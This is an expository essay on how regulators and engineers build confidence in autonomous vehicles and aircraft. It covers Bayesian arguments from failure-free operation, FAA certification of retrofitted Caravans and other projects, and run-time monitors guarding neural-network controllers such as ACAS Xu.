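Regulators can assess a new system's safety in stages rather than settle its lifetime safety on the first day. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the Airbus A320 as an example. The A320 had by then flown more than 62 million times, whereas test flights before certification might number about 1,000. A thousand flights provide little evidence about the safety of tens of millions, but some about the first six months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

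Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method for deciding how fast to deploy a new system. Many developers of driverless vehicles already start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much confidence this practice justifies, using three assumptions:

- every demand on the system, such as a trip or a mile, has the same unknown chance of causing a mishap;
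- mishaps on different demands are independent;
- before operation starts, the assessor has some justified degree of belief that the chance of a mishap is zero.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation would also require the assessor to assign a probability to every other failure rate, and few people could defend those assignments. Bishop and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every possible assignment and takes the least favourable answer. Their main result is that the chance of a future mishap then depends only on the initial belief and the ratio of future to past operation.

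A simple example shows how this works. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a system is practically failure-free. The other 10% covers every faulty version of it. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system survives the first period, say a year, without a mishap. A clean first year can come about in two ways: the system is sound (probability 0.9), or it is faulty and got lucky (probability 0.1*x*). A faulty system that got lucky then has a chance *x*ᵏ of also surviving the next *k* years. After a clean first year, the chance of a mishap during the next *k* years is therefore

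0.1*x*(1 − *x*ᵏ) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor picks the value that makes the chance of a mishap as large as possible. For one more year (*k* = 1), the worst value is *x* = 0.49, which means the system had about an even chance of getting through the first year, and the chance of a mishap is 2.6%. For ten more years, the worst value is *x* = 0.78, and the chance is 7.3%. The worst values are intermediate because a very unreliable system would almost certainly have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably keep going.

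The bound never exceeds 10%, however long the system operates, because a 90% chance that the system is sound leaves at most a 10% chance of a mishap. Before any operation, the bound is also 10% for the first year alone, since a faulty system might fail immediately. The method gives the first passengers and bystanders no assurance beyond the assessor's original belief, so the first period of operation has to be short or include some other safeguard.

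Confidence about the distant future also depends almost entirely on that belief. To be 95% confident of no mishap over a period as long as the one already observed, the assessor must start out 82% sure that the system is sound. For a period a hundred times as long, the assessor must already be 95% sure at the start, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

### How fast a fleet may grow

The ratio in this result is between amounts of operation, not lengths of time, so each bound covers a shorter period when the fleet grows. Suppose a company started with the 90% belief and has run 100 cars for a year without a mishap. If it keeps 100 cars, the 2.6% bound covers the next year and the 7.3% bound covers the next ten. If it runs 1,000 cars instead, they will drive as much in five weeks as the old fleet did in a year, so the 2.6% bound covers only those five weeks and the 7.3% bound covers only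 the next year.

Gradual growth is easier to support. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time. Bishop and colleagues show that *t* years of clean operation then cover the next (√(*k* + 1) − 1)*t* years, where *k* is the ratio of future to past driving that the assessor will accept. In the example, each clean year would support about five more months at 2.6%, or 2.3 years at 7.3%. If the fleet doubles every year, total driving also roughly doubles each year, and the 2.6% bound never covers more than about the next year.

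One of their examples is a fleet of vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles have run for two years without a mishap, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that none will occur in future operation and can accept *k* = 5. If the fleet stays at five vehicles, the record would justify that confidence for ten more years. If the factory adds ten vehicles a month, that period shrinks to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it at 15 months or more. A regulator could use such calculations to set conditions on expansion, which would be more precise than the common advice to proceed with caution.

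### Where the prior belief comes from

The numbers are only as reliable as the initial belief, and engineers have been badly wrong about systems they had checked carefully. Bishop and colleagues report that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), the same researchers later cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where pre-operation assessments were wrong.

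The belief that a mishap has zero chance of happening is especially hard to justify for a learned component. Bishop and colleagues don't expect this belief to be justified for cars on public roads. They consider it plausible for a vehicle in a mine or factory if a very simple safety monitor can stop the vehicle, because engineers may be able to check the monitor thoroughly.

For public roads, the method assumes a very low accident rate instead of zero. In one example, the assessor is 80% confident that a car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no mishap. A month of mishap-free testing with one car then supports three more car-months of driving. The approximation works for about a million kilometres, over which the assumed rate adds only 1% to the risk. A hundred test cars each driving 10,000 kilometres a month would cover that distance in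 a month. Beyond it, the developer needs stronger evidence from elsewhere, such as simulation or proofs about parts of the software. Even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents, and this version of the method cannot handle them because a single mishap reduces confidence in a failure-free system to zero.

Strong prior confidence in a car's safety shortens testing less than one might hope. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to RAND's problem. According to Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car's death rate is a hundredth of human drivers' still needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car beats the human rate. A car slightly worse than the average driver would have almost a 50% chance of driving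 that far without a death, so doing so only about doubles the odds in the car's favour, from 9:1 to 19:1.

### When old evidence still counts

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. One of the researchers behind the Bayesian work defended such idealised calculations in a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If a claim fails even when every past mile counts in full, it is clearly too optimistic. But a claim that passes may still be wrong if the software, the surroundings or the method of counting has changed.

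An accident-free record applies only to the software version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time. Retraining a neural network can alter all of its weights, so engineers cannot check only a few changed lines. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a learned system might make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

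If a developer can show that a change did not make the system worse, the old record still counts. But even a small doubt about the change can raise the risk bound considerably. In the 90% example, the bound for the second year was 2.6%. If the company installs an update that the assessor is 95% sure is no worse, the remaining 5% is added to the risk in the worst case, giving a bound of 7.6%. This nearly triples the bound and cancels most of the benefit of the clean year. A company that updates its software every month would face this problem twelve times a year.

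Summer driving is poor evidence about winter driving, and one test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will later operate. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much old evidence is worth when the same vehicle moves to conditions that are probably no worse. In their numerical example, an unchanged car has driven through the winter without failure and continues into summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident for each season that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car's summer failure rate is below one in 1,000.

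With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the confidence in this claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this minimum to about 89.9%, roughly as much as adding 120 clean summer ones would. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the initial beliefs limit how high the minimum can go.

The example depends heavily on the 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues motivate that confidence by supposing that difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. But people decide which scenarios to call difficult, and a neural network may have trouble with others. A network could handle rain well and fail in low sun, which would make summer more dangerous. The method also offers little to a company that moves from a dry city to a snowy one, because it would have no grounds for claiming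 that conditions are no worse. The method covers only changes in the vehicle's surroundings, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to its software for future work.

**Independent exposure.** A thousand trips along one street in fine weather provide much less information than a thousand trips in different places. Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor's doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free runs. Fleets justify this doubt because every car runs the same software. An unusual event, such as a storm that knocks out a city's traffic lights, can therefore expose the same fault in hundreds of cars on the same evening. The accumulated miles may not include any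 such event.

Somebody has to decide what counts as a mishap. Bishop and colleagues would prefer to count every event that could have led to an accident, but often only serious accidents are reliably reported. Under their basic method, a single mishap wipes out the confidence gained so far, so a company has a strong incentive to classify a near miss as harmless or to blame the other driver.

Even an accurate record can mislead if it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. In one of their examples, it makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of each kind. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many dangers the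 monitor had missed. They found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. When the monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it in simulation, and the count of false alarms is only as accurate as that simulation.

### What each change costs

A learned component has no service record of its own on the day it is installed, even if the aircraft it is added to has a long one. If the developer later fits it to another aircraft type, part of the record it has built up no longer applies, because the cameras may sit at a different height and the aircraft will respond differently to the same command. Nobody has a good way to measure how large that part is. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar enough to building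 an electronic flight-control system for experience with one to count towards the other, and found that no convincing measure of similarity existed.

Giving the component more authority changes what its accident-free record can show, even if the software and the aircraft stay the same. A pilot on board may take over in the most difficult moments, which the component must handle itself once the pilot is gone. A developer who adds authority in stages must therefore gather a new record at each stage, although earlier records may still help justify the starting belief.

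The maker of a new aircraft that flies without a pilot from the start avoids these restarts, since every hour flown counts towards the intended use. Fixed routes also help, because a small area with few kinds of situation is easier to sample and is closer to the mine or factory that Bishop and colleagues had in mind. But the aircraft has no service history, so its first flights depend almost entirely on evidence gathered before operation and carry the full risk if that evidence is wrong.

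Fleet size favours the retrofit. With 200 converted aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, a developer would need 18 months without a major failure to show that such failures are rarer than one per 100,000 hours. Even if giving the software more authority meant restarting the count twice, the three records would take four and a half years in total. A developer with ten newly designed aircraft, each flying the same hours, would need 30 years for one record. The retrofit's advantage depends on finding owners willing to convert 200 aircraft and on leaving the software unchanged while the hours accumulate. Even the larger fleet would need 150 years to show that hazardous failures are within their limit. For failures that rare, both developers need strong grounds for confidence before the first flight, and operating experience can add little to them.

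## What does adding autonomy to a certified aircraft prove?

A developer who retrofits an aircraft gathers most of this pre-flight evidence while applying for a supplemental type certificate. Reliable Robotics has announced nearly every step of its application since 2022, so its Caravan project is a good guide to what the process involves and how long it takes.

### From the rules to the certificate

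The FAA and the applicant first agree which rules apply and record this certification basis in an issue paper called G-1. Reliable's basis is Part 23 at Amendment 64, the same as Merlin's, and the FAA accepted it in August 2022, according to AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology*. The FAA can write an extra rule, called a special condition, for a novel feature that existing rules don't cover. Reliable needed none because it could work within the existing rules for small aeroplanes and airliners, according to Revolution.Aero's *FAA accepts Reliable Robotics certification plan in full*. Its automatic landing function, for example, borrows principles from airliner systems but doesn't need their costly ground equipment.

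The applicant and the FAA then settle the means of compliance in G-2 issue papers. Goldstein, in *Reliable Robotics Makes Progress On FAA Means Of Compliance*, describes four stages. The applicant explains its proposal, the FAA adds the requirements that the proposal raises, the two negotiate, and they agree and close the paper. Reliable was negotiating in early 2023. By February 2024, according to Reliable Robotics (2024), the FAA had accepted the tests and analysis the company will use to show that its navigation and autopilot systems are safe.

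A certification plan ties these agreements together and lists everything the applicant must deliver. The FAA approved Reliable's plan in June 2023, more than four years after the company submitted its first draft, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*. More detailed plans for individual systems had to follow. All these documents set out what the applicant will prove, but none is evidence that the aircraft is safe.

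Regulators audit the software at four points, called stages of involvement. They review the plans, then the requirements, design and code, then the testing, and finally the finished product. At the third audit they check, among other things, that every requirement has a test and that the tests cover all of the code. Engineers also test each piece of hardware separately and fly the modified aircraft. They use a simulator too, which they must show behaves like the real aircraft.

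If the FAA accepts the results, it issues the STC. An airline needs separate approval to operate the modified aircraft, and remotely piloted flights in controlled airspace also involve the FAA's air traffic organisation.

Even an impressive flight outside this process can prove much less. New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, flew a Caravan with its own autonomy system 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, and that the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. Joby flew under an experimental certificate for research, so it did not have to show that the system meets Part 23. The trip takes a Caravan less than 20 hours in the air. Even 20 hours without help would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system needs help less often than about once every seven hours.

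### What the Caravan's approval still covers

According to Fortune (2020), Reliable chose its aircraft because the FAA would have to certify only the company's software and safety plans, not the airframe or engine. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, likewise credits the company with splitting the certification problem in half.

The certification evidence for the Caravan's wings and engine largely still applies after autonomy is added. Its structural tests, stall speeds and fatigue limits do not depend on who is flying, so they remain valid unless the retrofit changes the weight, balance or loads. The retrofit still requires some new work, because a servo connected to the elevator could jam it or push it too hard, and the added computers draw electrical power that the original analysis did not include.

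The original safety assessment is harder to reuse because it relied on a pilot to notice faults and deal with them. Reliable plans to keep a pilot in the cockpit at first, instructing an always-on autopilot through a touchscreen, and later to move that pilot to a ground station. The table shows in simplified form how well some of the old assumptions hold.

| Event | Caravan as certified | Always-on autopilot, pilot in the cockpit | Pilot at a ground station |
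|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot fails | Pilot flies by hand | Pilot can still take over | Aircraft must keep flying itself |
| Smoke, vibration or ice | Pilot notices and decides what to do | The same | Sensors must detect it and report it to the ground |
| Another aircraft comes close | Pilot looks out of the window | The same | Radar and software replace the lookout |
| Engine stops | Pilot glides to a suitable field | The same, if the pilot takes over in time | Software or the remote pilot must choose the field |
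| Data link to the ground fails | Does not arise | Does not arise | Aircraft must land safely without instructions |

With a pilot in the cockpit, most of the aircraft's original safety argument still holds. The difficult moments are takeoff and landing, when a pilot has only seconds to react if the autopilot steers wrongly. Engineers then have to estimate how quickly pilots will respond, which Boeing misjudged on the 737 MAX.

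Once the pilot moves to the ground, engineers must reclassify the aircraft's failures by severity. Losing the autopilot might be a nuisance with a pilot on board but catastrophic without one, so the software would need a higher assurance level. The FAA roadmap describes the same shift as a transfer of responsibility from the operator to the system's designer when automation takes over a person's work.

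Rose (2025) told the U.S. House of Representatives in *Statement of Robert W. Rose* that Textron has delivered more than 3,000 Caravans and that Reliable's own cargo airline had made over 5,000 flights in three years. Pilots flew those aircraft in the conventional way, so the flights are likewise good evidence about the engine and the routes but don't show how well the new system lands.

### Starting where failure is minor

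The FAA recommends an incremental approach partly because nobody yet knows what evidence a learned component needs. According to its roadmap, AI techniques and uses vary too much for a single guideline. The FAA therefore wants companies to begin with real projects and agree with it on the evidence for each one in an issue paper. Special conditions then record the criteria so that later applicants can use them. After several projects of the same kind, the FAA plans to set out their common criteria in a position paper for that use, and eventually in general guidance.

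The roadmap combines this with the safety continuum, the range of risk that society accepts for different kinds of flying. Society accepts more risk for experimental aircraft and small drones than for scheduled airline flights. Developers can therefore try a technique where the consequences are mild before proposing it for airliners, and within any one aircraft they can begin with functions at a low assurance level. The FAA wants the early requirements to be proportionate, because heavy ones would stop companies from gaining the experience the plan depends on.

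This kind of experience does teach engineers to define an operating domain, check labels and keep training records, and it teaches regulators which questions to ask. Odd behaviour may also show up while it is still harmless, and the FAA wants to collect examples so that designers can prepare for them.

A good record in a function whose failure would be minor is weak evidence about the failure rate in one whose failure would be catastrophic. Even if the same network performed both functions, showing that it was reliable enough for the second would take at least ten thousand times as many failure-free hours.

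Projects at level D also avoid the problem of broken traceability, so even a hundred approvals at that level could leave it unsolved. The choice of task also matters. The FAA proposes to study networks that approximate a known calculation, networks that recognise something in an image, and networks that perceive an aircraft's surroundings. The Collins altitude adviser is of the first kind. A team could become expert at checking such networks and still not know how to check one that detects runways.

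The roadmap lists the step from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones as a subject for research. Developers would probably learn more from each increment if they kept the task the same and raised only the system's authority. A network that first displays its estimate of the runway's position and later uses it to steer the aircraft would at least process the same kinds of images at both stages, though its developers would still need new evidence about how often it fails.

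### Reliable Robotics and the question of AI on board

In August 2022, Reliable Robotics' supplemental type certificate (STC) was due in 2023. In mid-2023, Rose expected it in 18 to 24 months. In April 2026, the target was 2028, according to *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million For Autonomous Flight* (Alcock, 2026). In October 2026, Rose again expected certification in 18 to 24 months and put the version with the pilot on the ground at least three years away, according to *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation* (UA.News).

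The recent delay seems to come from producing the evidence rather than from disagreement over the rules. By April 2026, according to Reliable Robotics, the FAA had accepted the plans and the means of compliance and had closed the issue papers, and the company was delivering the evidence. Rose told Bloomberg, according to DroneXL, that the company knew what the FAA wanted and needed more engineers to produce it. This work has apparently not been quick, even with an old airframe and conventional algorithms.

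The company can already fly the aircraft with nobody inside. According to Aviation Week, in November 2023 a modified Caravan taxied, took off, flew a pattern and landed in about 12 minutes while a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away and four FAA inspectors watched. Another demonstration followed at Albuquerque in autumn 2026, but AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* noted that the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was on board. The US military has also judged the uncrewed version airworthy for its own use. DroneXL expects the hours flown for the Air Force to support the civil application, which is plausible only if the military and civil aircraft use the same software and equipment.

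Rose says the company uses no AI on the airplane, but in the same NBAA article he describes AI as "an algorithm that doesn't work yet", and by that definition no certified product could contain any. Other facts do support his statement. Engineers can use conventional methods to build both an autopilot and a flight-planning system that rejects routes into terrain. The absence of special conditions is also consistent with his statement, since the FAA expects to write them for learned systems.

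Collision avoidance is less clear-cut. The system that Reliable is developing for its remote pilots uses ACAS X, an algorithm that the FAA developed to replace the collision-warning logic in today's airliners. The FAA roadmap describes its risk models as products of machine learning. The method behind them is dynamic programming, in which engineers assign a cost to each bad outcome and a computer works out the cheapest action for every situation in advance. If *s* is the current situation, *a* an action such as "climb", and *s*′ a situation that might follow, the expected cost *Q* of the action is

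*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of each following situation, the sum runs over all of them, and the minimum is over the actions *a*′ available next. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. Alerting is then worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. The aircraft carries the results as tables and looks up the answer.

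ACAS X is therefore a borderline case. No engineer wrote the individual table entries, but they follow from costs and probabilities that an engineer can read and dispute. The weights of a neural network, by contrast, come from examples. Rose's statement is fair if "AI" refers to trained networks, but doubtful if the term is used as it is in the FAA roadmap.

Rose testified that the FAA has funded ACAS X since 2008 and still needs to improve it for use near airports. In tests at a Californian airport, Reliable Robotics found that the algorithm's output differed between cruising flight and flight near the airport. Reliable puts this function in a follow-on certification, so regulators would learn nothing about it from the first STC.

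### Merlin's language processing

Merlin has taken a learned component further into certification. On 6 August 2026, it announced that its flight control computer and automated communication system had passed their third software audit, which is the main review of testing (Merlin, 2026). New Zealand carried out the audit in coordination with the FAA. The last stages of certification are still to come.

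The audit provides the usual evidence for the flight control computer, which runs ordinary software. The separate issue paper on evidence covers the learned part of the communication system. The announcement gives neither the accuracy the regulator requires nor the accuracy the network has reached.

How accurate the speech-recognition network must be depends on whether someone else can catch its mistakes. Suppose a controller tells the aircraft to turn to heading 210 and the network transcribes it as 270. Pilots repeat instructions over the radio so that controllers can catch such mistakes, and if the system repeats "270", the controller can correct it. But if it repeats "210" and passes 270 to the flight control computer, the controller hears nothing wrong. Conventional software that rejects impossible commands wouldn't catch the error either, because the aircraft can fly both headings.

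A pilot in the cockpit may notice the wrong turn. If the network made an undetected error of this kind once in 1,000 instructions, and the pilot missed one such error in 100, an uncaught error would occur once in 100,000 instructions. Without the pilot, it would occur once in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how Merlin's first product could be approved with a network that is far too inaccurate for flight without a pilot.

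### Garmin Autoland

Autoland, a system made by the US avionics company Garmin and first certified in 2020, can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help in an emergency where the pilot can no longer fly. Once a passenger presses a button or the system starts by itself, it chooses an airport, announces the emergency over the radio, lands and stops the aircraft. Garmin publicly describes Autoland as conventional automation and does not mention a learned component. The approvals that AIN listed beside Alcock's article include those for the Epic E1000 AX and the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, both single-engine turboprops.

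Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025 in Colorado, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically and flew the aircraft to a safe landing at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had remained conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. They could have taken over, so even this landing was not quite the case Garmin designed for.

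One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed in half of all emergencies would have an even chance of passing its first. But an emergency system can be less reliable than one that flies all the time. Suppose pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours and Autoland then fails once in 100 attempts. Together, these would cause one crash in 100 million hours. A system that flies continuously, with nobody to take over, could itself fail only once in 100 million hours to match that, which is the figure Rose gives for a certifiable system. A landing system that fails once in 100 attempts would therefore be too unreliable for daily cargo flights, though it would save many lives in emergencies.

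Autoland therefore shows that regulators will approve giving conventional software full authority over an aircraft when nobody else can fly it. Autoland must also not interfere at other times, and a healthy pilot can switch it off.

### Daedalean's attempt

Daedalean, a Swiss company, tried to certify a learned function. With the avionics maker Avidyne, it developed PilotEye, which uses cameras and neural networks to detect other aircraft, including those that send out no radio signal, and shows them to the pilot. The two companies sought an STC from the FAA and planned to have EASA validate it. Daedalean was well prepared, having worked with EASA on the early studies of learning assurance and with the FAA on research into finding runways with neural networks.

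PilotEye also fit the FAA's advice. If the network misses an aircraft, the pilot is hardly worse off than before, because the pilot is still looking out of the window, unless the display has made the pilot look out less. In a pilotless aircraft, the same network would have to find nearly everything itself. A record of helping pilots would not show how often it misses aircraft that the pilots saw anyway, unless somebody checked the recordings.

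The companies' target dates passed without any announced approval, and in 2025 Destinus, a European maker of military drones, agreed to buy Daedalean. Nothing public shows that the network failed a test or that a regulator rejected it. A small company can run out of money or find better customers long before a regulator decides. The outcome is evidence about how hard such a project is to finance, but it provides almost no evidence about whether regulators can approve a learned traffic detector.

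### Approvals for learned components

As far as is publicly known, none of these four projects has obtained civil approval for a trained network. Garmin's approvals and Reliable's agreements with the FAA concern functions that engineers can specify and trace. They are evidence that conventional automation can be added to an old aircraft, but not that learned components can. Developers have mostly kept trained networks out of functions whose failure would be catastrophic, so even a perfect safety record for these retrofits would not show whether the networks can perform those functions safely.

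So far, adding learned components to certified aircraft has produced agreements about what evidence is needed, between Merlin and New Zealand's regulator and between Collins and the FAA. These agreements are useful because a developer who knows what a regulator will require can plan and finance the work. If Merlin's communication system is approved, it will be the first of these projects to show that the results can also satisfy a regulator. The approval would cover a network that interprets radio calls with a pilot in the cockpit, and Merlin would have to make its case again before removing the pilot.

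## Can conventional software guard a learned component?

Developers who cannot show that a neural network is reliable enough for a critical function can guard it with software that they can verify, an approach called run-time assurance. The network controls the vehicle as long as the result stays safe, and a simpler, trusted system takes over when it doesn't. Most of the required proof then concerns the simpler system.

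### The parts of the guard

A guard for the network that steers an aircraft along the runway could look like this:

- **Learned function:** the network computes the steering from camera images.
- **Monitor:** several times a second, a conventional program compares the aircraft's satellite position with a surveyed map of the runway.
- **Switch:** it passes on the network's steering commands or cuts them off and connects the backup.
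- **Backup controller:** it holds the wheels straight and brakes.
- **Safe region:** this is the set of positions, headings and speeds from which the backup can still stop the aircraft on the runway.

The monitor has to act while the aircraft is still inside the safe region. Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 30 metres per second (about 60 knots), pointing two degrees off the centreline. If the brakes take one second to engage and then slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it rolls another 180 metres and drifts 6.3 metres towards the edge. At twice the speed it drifts 23 metres, which is more than the 15 metres between the centreline and the edge of a 30-metre-wide runway. A backup that only brakes could therefore be enough at low speed, but it would also need to steer at high speed.

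The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced this arrangement in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to replace control software while a system was running. Developers certify the monitor and the backup in advance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that developers cannot simply give every component its own guard, because components interact. For example, one guard might slow an aircraft down just when it needs speed for a climb commanded by another.

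In aviation, the standards body ASTM has turned the idea into a standard practice, F3269. The slides for *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) cite its 2021 edition as an example of growing advice to use run-time assurance for complex functions that developers cannot trust. They also list Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

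A backup for a more complicated task can be hard to prove safe in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which the computer keeps predicting where the backup would take the vehicle and stores the latest path it has found to be safe. The vehicle can switch to that path at any time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of run-time checks on neural networks controlling groups of F-16s. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions, though the proof depends on the accuracy of the model of how the aircraft move.

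### How rarely the guard may fail

The basic arithmetic is a single multiplication:

hazard rate = rate of unsafe outputs × chance that the guard fails, given an unsafe output.

If the network produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 hours and the target is one hazard in 10 million hours, the guard may fail on at most one unsafe output in 10,000. The guard fails if the monitor misses an unsafe output or the backup cannot correct it, so each might be allowed to fail on one unsafe output in 20,000.

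If a guard misses fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe outputs, the network can produce them 10,000 times as often as it could without the guard. But ordinary operation cannot show that the guard is good enough. Demonstrating that miss rate with 95% confidence would require the guard to catch about 30,000 unsafe outputs in a row. If the network produces one every 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system against the same target.

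The guard helps because engineers can test it without waiting for the network to make errors. They can feed 30,000 wrong steering commands into a simulator and watch what happens, and they can inspect the guard's code by conventional methods. But the invented errors have to resemble the real ones. Developers also need evidence about the network itself, because if it errs once in 100 hours rather than once in 1,000, the hazard rate is ten times higher.

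A guard can also lower the design assurance level that the network needs. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that current practice allows the untrusted function to drop from level A to level C, but no lower, if the guard meets level A. Developers can claim this reduction only once in a design. Level C is the highest level that the first issue of ARP6983 will cover, so a guard could bring the runway system within its scope. But level C is also the lowest level at which DO-178C calls for low-level requirements and structural coverage.

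The reduction also requires that the guard detect every failure condition of the network, in all operating conditions, and that no failure of the network can disable the guard. Fenn and colleagues think developers can keep the guard separate in this way but doubt whether they can guarantee that it detects every failure condition. They also doubt whether a learned function can reach level C.

### Shared blind spots and false alarms

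Multiplying the two failure rates gives the wrong answer if engineers use the monitor's average failure rate instead of its failure rate when the network errs. Suppose the monitor uses a camera, and low sun blinds it for one hour in 10,000. Multiplying this by the network's one error in 1,000 hours gives an apparent hazard rate of one in 10 million hours, exactly the target. But low sun also makes the network err more often. If a tenth of the network's errors happen in those conditions, the monitor misses one error in ten, and the real hazard rate is one in 10,000 hours, a thousand times the target.

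Separate cameras can still fail together if the sun blinds both, and so can separate programs if the same faulty software processes the images they receive. To reduce shared faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or types of sensor.

Fenn and colleagues consider giving the monitor a separate sensor to check whether conditions suit the network. For example, if a network was trained only on clear days, a monitor with a visibility sensor could disconnect it when visibility is poor. They cite an objection by Jha and colleagues that the main system will always have better perception than its monitor. Jha and colleagues therefore argue that the monitor should build its own picture of the surroundings from the main system's sensors. That would give the monitor better data but make it less independent. The objection has less force when the monitor's task is easier than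 the network's, as it is with checking visibility.

**False alarms.** A monitor that switches too readily can also be dangerous. At ten checks per second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. One false alarm per million checks would then cause an unnecessary switch about every 28 hours, or about 36 false alarms for every real error. If one unnecessary switch in 100,000 led to an accident, the false alarms alone would cause more than three times as many accidents as the target allows. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more real errors.

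TCAS II, the collision-warning system in today's airliners, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

### A network with a table of right answers

ACAS Xu is the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. It advises no turn, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong one (3 degrees per second). The advice depends on the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Its table of precomputed answers covers a grid of possible encounters and needs more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, totalling under three megabytes, to imitate the table.

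In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked selected properties of these networks for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Each network has 300 neurons that replace negative sums with zero. For any fixed combination of positive and negative sums, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their program searches for an input that violates the property, and if none exists, the property holds. During the search, it temporarily lets neurons break the zeroing rule and then repairs them. It considers a neuron's positive and negative cases separately only when repairs keep failing.

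The program proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. On a property about slow, distant aircraft, it timed out on four of the 45 networks. It also found an encounter in which one network's output contradicted the table. Six of the ten properties concerned only one network each. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed.

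Checking ten properties cannot show that the networks match the table everywhere. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of the situations where it calls for no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it calls for one. Because most situations call for no turn, a single average would have hidden the lower agreement on turns. Some of the differences may be harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one.

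A hybrid design deals with such errors by keeping part of the table. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) fixed both aircraft's speeds and divided the possible encounters at those speeds into 304,000 boxes, with table entries at the corners. For each box, verification tools checked whether the network could give any advice that the table would not. Where the tools could not rule this out, the designers kept the table's entries as a "safety net". In flight, a small program checks whether the current encounter lies in one of these boxes. If so, the aircraft uses the table; otherwise it uses the network.

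This monitor only has to compare a few numbers with the edges of a box, because engineers already judged the network's advice before the flight. They could do this because the approved table defines the right answer, the number of boxes is finite, and the table can serve as the backup. Adding a learned component to an existing system is unusually easy when all three conditions hold.

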